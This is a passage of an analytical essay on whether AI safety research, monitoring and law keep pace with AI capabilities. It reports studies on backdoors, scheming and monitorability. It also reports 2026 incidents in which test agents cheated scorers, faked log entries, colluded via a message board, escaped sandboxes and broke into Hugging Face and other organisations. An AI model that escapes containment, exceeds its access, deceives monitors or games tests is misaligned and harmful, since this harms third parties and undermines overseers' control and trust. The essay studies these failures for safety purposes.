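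The Backdoor Code result is also less alarming than it looks, because stronger Houdinis were better at writing working backdoors but no better at hiding them. Much of their advantage came from coding skill, and that part of the advantage should stop growing once models can write a working backdoor every time.

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the games are much simpler than real oversight. They told the models to misbehave, whereas a model that had learned to deceive during training might behave differently. Playing an escaping AI in a story is much easier than escaping. The backdoors were often obvious to people, and real debaters might collude against the judge. The players were models such as GPT-4o, which are now much less capable than the best models. The exact percentages are probably a poor guide to a current company's monitoring, but the finding that an otherwise sensible method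 can fail when the capability gap is large seems more likely to remain true.

They also work out what happens if a developer has to pass such a test repeatedly and any failure means permanent loss of control. If each round fails with probability p and rounds come τ months apart, the chance of still having control after t months is

P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If each round carried an illustrative 10% risk of losing control, the chance of keeping control would fall to half after about 6.6 rounds. That would take about six and a half years at one round a year, but about 20 months at one round every three months. Faster development shortens the time even if oversight is just as reliable in each round.

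### Learning from a weaker supervisor

An overseer may have to train a stronger model as well as catch it misbehaving. In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested a small version of this problem. They trained a small model on a task, had it label examples, and then trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. The larger model could become more accurate than the small one. The researchers attributed this to the larger model already having much of the relevant knowledge, which the imperfect labels drew out.

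Goel, Strüber and colleagues repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). The larger models averaged 75.1% accuracy at the start, and their supervisors averaged 79.2%. After training on the supervisors' labels, the larger models reached 82.5%. Training on correct labels would have brought them to 86.3%, so weak supervision recovered a little under half of the difference between the supervisors' accuracy and that score.

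This is a real gain, but the supervisors had 1 to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the students 7 to 9 billion. The gap between people and a superhuman system could be much larger. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), which tests a different version of the method, suggests that the size of the gap matters. In its experiments, a supervisor with 7 billion parameters improved a student of the same size far more than a supervisor with 1.5 billion did. But larger students made better use of weak supervision. As in the oversight games, stronger models can help as long as the supervisor isn't too far behind.

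### Models that make the same mistakes

A model that checks another is useful only if it notices mistakes the other one misses. Counting how often two models agree is a poor way to test this, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. Goel and colleagues build on a measure that removes this expected agreement:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

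Here agreement means that both models are right or both are wrong. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 82% of questions and are both wrong on 1%. If they instead agree on 91%, their similarity is 0.5 and they are both wrong on 5.5%. When the first model is wrong, the second is then also wrong 55% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors are unrelated. This makes the second model a much worse check on the first, even though both are just as accurate.

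The full measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is. Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of difficult multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate models made mistakes that were more alike.

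Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favour models that resemble them. One judge, a large Qwen model, rated a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across nine judges, the bias remained after the researchers controlled for the judged models' accuracy.

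Stronger judges partly make up for this, because their scores depended more on whether an answer was right. But a panel of strong judges may be less independent than it looks. That is a problem for plans such as Anthropic's "bumpers", which rely on several checks failing for different reasons. However, the data come from multiple-choice tests from early 2025 or before, and Goel and colleagues haven't shown what causes the similarity. A developer could also deliberately choose checkers that differ from each other, or use tools that don't rely on a language model's judgement.

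### AI systems doing safety research

Experiments now give some support to the hope that better models will speed up safety research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an automated agent that used extra training to reduce faults such as political bias. A month later, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) addressed how alignment can keep up with models that help to build their successors.

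The experiment behind that announcement returned to OpenAI's 2023 problem of training a strong model using only a weaker one's supervision. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents that proposed and tested methods for doing this. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model's ceiling each method closed. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97% in five more days, for about $18,000. But the models they trained had only 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, and The Decoder reports that the gain vanished when Anthropic tried the best method on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.

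A larger study followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten faults that existing tests can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief), reward hacking, power seeking, and obeying harmful requests disguised by a jailbreak.

For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters for half an hour. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety tests. The agents could see their scores and each other's results but not the test questions. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

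A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, raising a safety result from 60% to 80% would earn a score of one half, because it closes half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, so a method that made no improvement on one test scored zero overall.

The agents found improvements for all ten faults. Their top methods also did better than the untrained model on a test the agents never saw, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Using varied tests was important because methods developed against only one test didn't carry over to new ones.

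For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who each had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written about one of the faults. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea. Their ideas covered seven of the ten faults. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%.

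Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could see how their ideas performed and try again, while the humans couldn't. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which would have scored well by luck. The study is better evidence about cost and scale, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help, which suggests that choosing the first idea wasn't what limited them.

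The claim that the methods preserved general ability also calls for some caution, because the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company might not accept a drop that large in a product, even if the fix worked.

Chen and colleagues then ran a test closer to real development, asking Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released version. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples. This is impressive, though Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit. The two models were almost equally capable, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of capabilities,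 so the trial provides little evidence about aligning a much stronger successor.

The agents sometimes cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%), mostly because an agent had re-run the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the flagged methods became the reported method for a fault. But the agents and the final reviewer of suspicious cases were both Claude Opus 4.8, so the reviewer may have shared the agents' blind spots.

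The study's most important limitation for the pacing problem is its half-hour training runs. They allowed hundreds of attempts, but some faults may appear only when a model works for days. If so, Chen and colleagues warn, alignment research could improve more slowly than capability research. The study supports the hope that AI can fix known, measurable faults quickly, but it mostly doesn't test the objection from Bowkis and colleagues about fuzzier research.

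### Whether safety scores measure safety

All of these experiments need a way to tell whether a model has become safer. Ren, Basart and colleagues showed in *Safetywashing* (2024) that many popular safety tests mostly measured general capability. A company could build a bigger model and present its higher safety scores as progress in safety research, a practice they called "safetywashing".

The researchers first gave each model a single capability score, using the weighted mix of ordinary benchmarks that best separated the models. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in benchmark results among 26 chat models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, 0% means there is no relationship, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on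 the safety test.

| Test | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Avoiding power seeking in text games | −46.1% |
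| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Several supposed safety tests were about as closely correlated with capability as mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American university entrance exams, are with each other (81.5%).

The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject being measured. Calibration error had little to do with accuracy, but the Brier score, another common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and what happens, so it depends on both accuracy and calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and always assigns its answers a 60% probability is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score on yes-or-no questions is 0.24 (lower is better). A model that is always right but assigns its answers only a 90% probability has worse calibration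 and a much better Brier score of 0.01.

A high correlation can be helpful. For example, bigger models are better at avoiding false beliefs without special effort, which is useful when people need them to do so. But this isn't evidence that safety research is keeping up. The negative correlations are more worrying because they concern how models behave rather than what they know, and that behaviour got worse as models got stronger.

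The finding also makes the debate game's results harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues used questions from TruthfulQA, and stronger judges did better. Those judges may have done better partly because they knew more of the answers, rather than because they were better at seeing through a misleading argument.

Later studies of agents find a less clear relationship between capability and safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between general capability and safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues compared four agent-safety tests on up to 22 models. General knowledge correlated at +0.60 with success at ordinary tasks but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. When they added more models, the negative correlation weakened to −0.16, but the uncertainty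 was too large to tell whether the relationship had changed.

Small samples can be misleading. Wang and colleagues found an apparently strong trade-off between recognising safe behaviour and refusing harmful tasks across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 across 18 models. Studies of safety trends often have to rely on small groups of models, so any single correlation warrants caution.

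Some of the tests also reward the wrong thing. R-Judge tests whether a model can tell if an AI agent's recorded actions were unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the test's main measure and beat five of the 21 models that gave usable answers. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and counts a failed attempt as safe, so a model can score well by being incompetent. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm score of the 18 models and was one of the weakest on difficult science questions, though other weak models scored badly on AgentHarm.

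Models of similar capability also differed in safety depending on which company made them. This could reflect the companies' safety training, though Wang and colleagues haven't shown that it does. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, is consistent with that explanation. It reports that safety training reduced vulnerability substantially more than greater capability alone would predict. Safety of this kind seems to depend on deliberate work, so it matters whether companies do that work.

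### Reading a model's reasoning

A model that reasons more in writing gives a monitor more to read, but the writing is useful only if people can follow it and it contains the reasoning behind the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind call these two properties legibility and coverage, and use a second model to read the chain of thought and rate both. Several frontier models received high ratings on difficult benchmarks.

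That result describes how models reason when they have no incentive to hide anything. Emmons and colleagues say that developers still need separate stress tests for models that deliberately evade monitoring. High scores for one generation of models also don't guarantee high scores for the next, because a change in training can make the written reasoning less informative.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, list some ways a model's written reasoning can become less useful to monitors. A developer may train the model to write shorter reasoning, or may reward it for reasoning that a monitor doesn't flag, which can teach it to write harmless-looking text. They propose an extra stage of training that strengthens the statistical link between the written reasoning and the final output. In three models whose reasoning had become less useful, this training restored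 most or all of the lost usefulness. It also made unsafe behaviour easier to predict in models that had no such loss.

This supports the view that safety techniques can adapt. Monitoring doesn't have to become less effective as training methods change, and developers may be able to repair it when it does. But they first have to measure the decline, and then use time and computing power for another stage of training.

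### Models that recognise tests

Better safety scores are weak evidence of safety if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness" and often look for it with a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity to tell test prompts from ordinary ones.

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reported that evaluation awareness grows with model size across four model families, following a power law that would let developers forecast how aware a larger model will be. However, Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, tested 11 models, with more sizes from each family, and found no simple universal trend. In some families, the awareness signal fluctuated or fell as model size increased. The signal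 was also clearest in late layers of smaller models but in early layers of larger ones, so researchers who measured the wrong layer could mistake that shift for a change in awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found the distinction in all six models it examined. At the best layer, the probes scored above 0.7 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. These scores don't show that the models acted on the distinction. Manek found that the internal signals were consistently stronger than any sign of it in the models' behaviour.

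*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results seemed unreliable. However this problem changes with model size, evaluators can't assume that a test they trusted for one model will work for the next.

### From the laboratory to deployment

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 agent-safety tests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to real systems. This is a sensible way to keep mistakes from hurting anyone, but it leaves out unexpected connections and people who use a model in ways its developer never considered. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviewed 210 safety tests and found that 79% reduce safety to a pass or fail rate and ignore severity,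 so a rude answer can count the same as a catastrophic one.

Rare failures are also hard to find with tests of ordinary size. The tests Chen and colleagues used averaged about 200 questions. Even if a model passed all 200, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To rule out a rate above one in a million with the same confidence, a tester would need about three million passes in a row on questions that resemble real requests.

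Developers make agents more capable through extensive further training on other tasks, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their fixes survive it. A fix could pass every laboratory test and then stop working before release. The company can find out only by testing the final model again, when it has the least time to act on a bad result.

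## What the record of deployed systems shows

By 2026, finished models had become hard to test. Testers were running out of tasks difficult enough to measure the best models, and some models cheated so often that their scores meant little. The published record from that year also covers models that companies were running only internally. These models matter because the most serious incidents happened during companies' own tests, with the usual safeguards switched off.

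### When models outgrow the tests

METR attached a notice to its time-horizon chart saying that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The main reason is that METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks it was using take a person eight hours or more.

If a model passes short tasks and fails long ones, the results show roughly where its chance of success falls to one half. If it passes most of the long ones too, METR has to extend the curve beyond its data. Rearranging the curve's formula gives the horizon h of a model that passes a share p of tasks of length t:

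h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/b)

Suppose that b, the steepness of the curve, is 1 and a model passes eight out of ten 16-hour tasks. Its horizon is then 64 hours. Passing one more task would more than double the estimate, to 144 hours. If the model passes eight tasks but b is 0.6, the horizon is about 161 hours.

Errors in the estimated human times add to the problem. They weaken the measured link between task length and success, which makes the fitted curve too flat. One approach METR (2026) tried in March suggested that correcting for this would lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Capping task lengths at eight hours had a smaller effect, of 10 to 15%.

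Cheating makes the measurements even less certain. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's new flagship model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. The model exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task didn't allow. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

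| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all, discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference depends entirely on how METR counts cheating. At a doubling time of four months, that difference equals a year and a half of progress.

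None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts leaves no results for several of the long tasks that would be most informative. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

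METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still judged, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research. That was reasonable, but an independent evaluator had to rely partly on the developer's own results.

### What outside evaluators can see

METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its findings. METR understood this review as a check for confidential information and says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

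More access of the usual kind wouldn't solve everything. METR argues that a traditional pre-release test can't show whether a model has become better behaved or just better at avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour in fairly obvious ways. METR found this reassuring, because a company that notices these faults would probably notice worse ones too. It gave some of the credit to OpenAI's extensive monitoring of internal use. METR says it could become more worried if later models show much less misbehaviour, since they may have learned to evade the monitors.

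METR published this assessment on 26 June. On the same day, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests gained administrator access to a shared internal service, according to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was monitoring most of its internal coding agents, but it wasn't monitoring the reasoning of the agents in these tests. METR's reassurance held only for the parts of the company that OpenAI was monitoring, and an outside evaluator with limited access is unlikely to find the unmonitored parts.

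Time was also short when OpenAI invited investigators in after the July break-in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, planned to spend two days on site but ended up spending six, after their early drafts raised questions about the data. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 very long transcripts to examine, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

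OpenAI set the date range, could redact anything that wasn't public, and limited the investigators to 30 quotations from the agents' raw reasoning. METR took no payment and says it noted in the report any redaction that was important to its conclusions. It also admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. It says this worry affected some judgement calls during drafting, but the investigators stand by their findings.

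The agreement didn't cover the questions that matter most for the pacing problem. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists several subjects the team couldn't investigate, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI for information about all of these.

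### How long the incidents went unnoticed

OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to have no contact with each other or with the internet. Some of them had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. They found a way to exchange messages on a message board, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. METR found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

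*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports simpler incidents, in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake. The models mostly assumed the real systems were part of the exercise.

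| Incident | When it happened | When the developer noticed | When the public learned | What the developer changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents exchange messages and reach the internet | From May 2026 | Late May (one internal team), with further alerts on 27 June and 5 July | August | Rebuilt the shared service and closed known routes, 5–6 July |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face found on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | Stricter isolation, wider monitoring, clearer rules for stopping tests |
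| Claude models break into three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 30 July | Real-time blocking of escape attempts, new practices for outside testers |

After the alert of 19 July led OpenAI to investigate, the company took about a day to start containing the agents and another day to tell the public. But nearly eight weeks had passed since one of its teams first saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. Hugging Face had already caught and contained the attack. It announced this five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

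OpenAI had two other chances to prevent the break-in. On 27 June, an alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the shared service, staff discovered that the agents had been controlling it. They rebuilt the service, unintentionally wiping the message board, but the leaders handling the response didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed warning signs and failed to act on them.

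The attack moved much faster than the response. Once agents could run commands on a single Hugging Face machine, they gained administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Someone who reviewed the logs once a day could easily have discovered the attack only after the agents had that access.

Anthropic took longer to notice its three incidents. It began its review two days after OpenAI's disclosure and had identified all three by the next day. Six of the 141,006 test runs it searched were involved, or about one in 23,500, so a check of a few hundred transcripts would almost certainly have missed them. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed the intrusions either, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

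The office of US Representative Casar wrote to Anthropic that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure. The case also shows how useful disclosure can be, because OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to find a problem that had gone unnoticed for three months.

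### Safeguards that companies had but weren't using

According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chains of thought but didn't run them on these tests, so a lack of monitoring techniques explains little of the delay. OpenAI also left out protections included in customers' versions because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. When it later repeated this kind of test with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold in some cases.

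OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be optimistic, because the company used the incident to make its monitors better at spotting this kind of behaviour, so the same incident is probably an easy test for them. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and on 27 June they let the test continue.

Anthropic had a similar gap. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only had automated systems review a sample of transcripts afterwards. It relied largely on the correct setup of the test environment to keep its models away from real systems.

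Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, it didn't run them on conversations with its contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic had the technique and had chosen to use it, but for eleven months failed to apply it everywhere.

This evidence supports the view that companies often neglect safety techniques they already have. But better use of those techniques wouldn't have solved every problem. OpenAI had tested its isolated environment, and its agents still got out by combining previously unknown software flaws.

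The agents also worked on deceiving the test's scorer. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained false entries that made it look as if an agent had run one command when it had run another. All the cases it saw were small trials, and Greenblatt reports no sign that agents managed to alter the original records afterwards. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. It isn't clear how this fits with METR's finding. OpenAI may mean that the logs remained intact, but an intact log can still mislead a monitor if an agent supplied false information.

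### Training faults that outpaced the checks

Anthropic gives the clearest example of safety work falling behind. Models learn many of their skills by attempting tasks in training environments that reward success. If a task is impossible, or easy to cheat on, a model may learn to cheat. Anthropic uses automated tools to flag such environments, and a person decides how to handle each one. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than this system could vet them, and it says faults started "outpacing our ability to filter or fix them".

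It also found that some training runs had accidentally trained a model on its own chain of thought, which could teach the model to hide its real reasoning.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. It found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using, even though it had been building tools to catch such problems since Claude Sonnet 3.7. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so faulty environments stayed in use longer.

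To see how much harm these faults could do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems, much as OpenAI's agents had done. The same model behaved less badly before this training, as did several released Claude models. This is good evidence that faulty training can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't claim that faulty training fully explains the real incidents. OpenAI found a similar pattern in its own records, where attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had become more common during training and some had earned rewards.

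Tests before release didn't reveal how serious the problem was. In a later assessment of its incidents, Anthropic says that its audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. That failure is a bigger problem for the "bumpers" plan than a badly configured test would be, because the plan depends on at least one audit raising a warning. Anthropic also says that improving monitoring and reducing cheating both get harder as models advance. It has since added tests for this behaviour, including an exercise with no legitimate solution, but these will be most useful against failures like the ones it has already seen.

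### What the companies got right

Some checks worked. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed signs of cheating while it was training Claude Mythos Preview. It discarded three days of training, changed the environments, and continued from an earlier version of the model.

In April, Anthropic also concluded that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams paused most new features. By early summer, most teams had met the company's targets. Few regulators could redirect so many engineers so quickly, although the effort overlooked evaluations, where the July incidents came to light.

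Both companies extended their monitoring within about six weeks of the Hugging Face disclosure. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. For models in the class of its next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, the rule covers all tool use. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't confirm within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

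Anthropic built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment before the model can carry them out. Anthropic also asks outside testers to check that every task has a solution. This simple precaution might have helped OpenAI. Before the break-in, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its test, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

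Newer models may also behave better. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models in Anthropic's incidents, realised in all four of its runs that its target was real and carried on anyway. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation. A newer, unreleased model recognised that its target was real and stopped, but it had already broken in. Anthropic cautions that three isolated incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

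Developers also strengthen their safeguards before releasing a model, but they have little time to meet higher requirements. Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI wrote for itself, the company rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. It must have safeguards in place before releasing a model rated High, and also during development if the rating is Critical. OpenAI first treated a newly launched model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical in September, which gave it about seven months to prepare for the stricter requirements.

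The July break-in shows why safeguards during development matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High and described its launch safeguards as the most robust the company had built. Within days, copies of the same model took part in the attack on Hugging Face because OpenAI was running them without those safeguards in its own tests. Greenblatt estimates that these copies accounted for about 5% of the activity. The rest came mainly from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so safeguards applied only at release would not have covered it.

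### How much AI speeds up research

If AI speeds up capability research more than safety research, the safety lag could become more dangerous even while companies improve their safeguards. Several estimates exist of how much AI speeds up capability research, but they measure different things.

Anthropic reported that its contributors add eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase as they did before AI. Research may have sped up by less, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it eight times faster, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, the eightfold increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

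The company as a whole may speed up by less than that, since research also depends on computing power and waiting for experiments to finish. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it didn't believe AI had doubled the pace, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its earlier pace by October seems to contradict this, but METR attributed only about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2, it would have risen to 1.2 without the extra help from AI, so AI made research about 1.7 times faster. The same calculation for METR's range of 1.3 to 3 gives roughly 1.2 to 2.1.

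So the two findings are compatible, and it is still unclear whether AI has at least doubled Anthropic's speed. The calculation is rough, and its result may be too low because AI was already helping with research in the earlier period.

None of these estimates measures safety research separately. OpenAI's count of safety workweeks measures only effort, and the experiments in which AI agents did safety research used problems that existing tests could measure. Anthropic acknowledges that some failures are so rare or so recent that no benchmark exists for them. Before July, for example, there was no benchmark for a large group of agents secretly cooperating across separate tests.

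Anthropic's trouble with its training environments is an example of work speeding up unevenly. The company produced more and more environments, but a person still had to judge each one that its tools flagged. We can't tell from one example how common this is, but it fits Carlsmith's worry that safety work will still depend on scarce human labour after other parts of AI development have sped up.

### How far to trust companies' own accounts

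Much of the evidence about these incidents comes from the companies responsible for them. Their admissions are fairly credible, since a company has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure, but their explanations and claims about fixes deserve more caution.

Anthropic's account of its three incidents became more serious over time. On 30 July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. By 31 August, it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, namely that the models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its audits had missed how severe the misalignment was. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its view in public, but a legislator who had read only the first post would have thought the incidents much less serious.

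OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in a day after discovering it, but did not publish its full account of the warnings it had missed until five weeks later. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological weapons filters on 14 August, about four months after the gap ended, in a report that also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". These delays are shorter than the time most legislation takes, but longer than the 13 hours in which agents took over much of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

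The number of published incidents is also a poor guide to which companies are safest. A company that searches 141,006 test runs and reports what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log them systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' own investigations. Without consistent records, a rise in reported incidents could mean models are becoming more dangerous or companies are watching them more closely.

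## How fast law has moved on AI

Legal lag is easier to measure than safety lag because governments date their documents. But the size of the lag depends on which of a law's dates are used. Lawmakers propose a law, adopt it and bring it into force. Its first duties may apply later, and the power to punish companies that ignore them may come later still.

The table compares the EU's AI Act with three narrower sets of rules. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers of frontier models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. China's interim measures cover generative AI services that companies offer to the public.

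| Law | Proposed | Adopted | First duties | Enforcement powers | Proposal to first duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 21 April 2021 | 13 June 2024 | 2 February 2025 (banned uses), 2 August 2025 (general-purpose models) | 2 August 2025 (banned uses), 2 August 2026 (general-purpose models) | 45 months |
| California SB 53 | 7 January 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 12 months |
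| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 (main duties) | 1 January 2027 | 22 months |
| China's generative AI measures | 11 April 2023 | July 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2023 | 4 months |

These laws differ too much for their speeds to be compared directly. The AI Act regulates AI in 27 countries, from recruitment software to medical devices, whereas SB 53 mostly requires a handful of companies to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. SB 53 also had a head start, because its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Counting from the earlier bill, California took almost 23 months to bring a law into force. China's internet regulator had already written rules for recommendation algorithms and synthetic media, and it could issue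 new ones without a legislative vote.

The last column also counts from the proposal, while legal lag starts when the capability or harm appears. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. China had rules in force 258 days later. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect after 976 days, and the European Commission could fine their developers after 1,341.

### What 1,198 days means

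The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, 1,198 days after the Commission proposed it. At METR's original doubling time of 207 days, that makes

1,198 / 207 = 5.8 doublings

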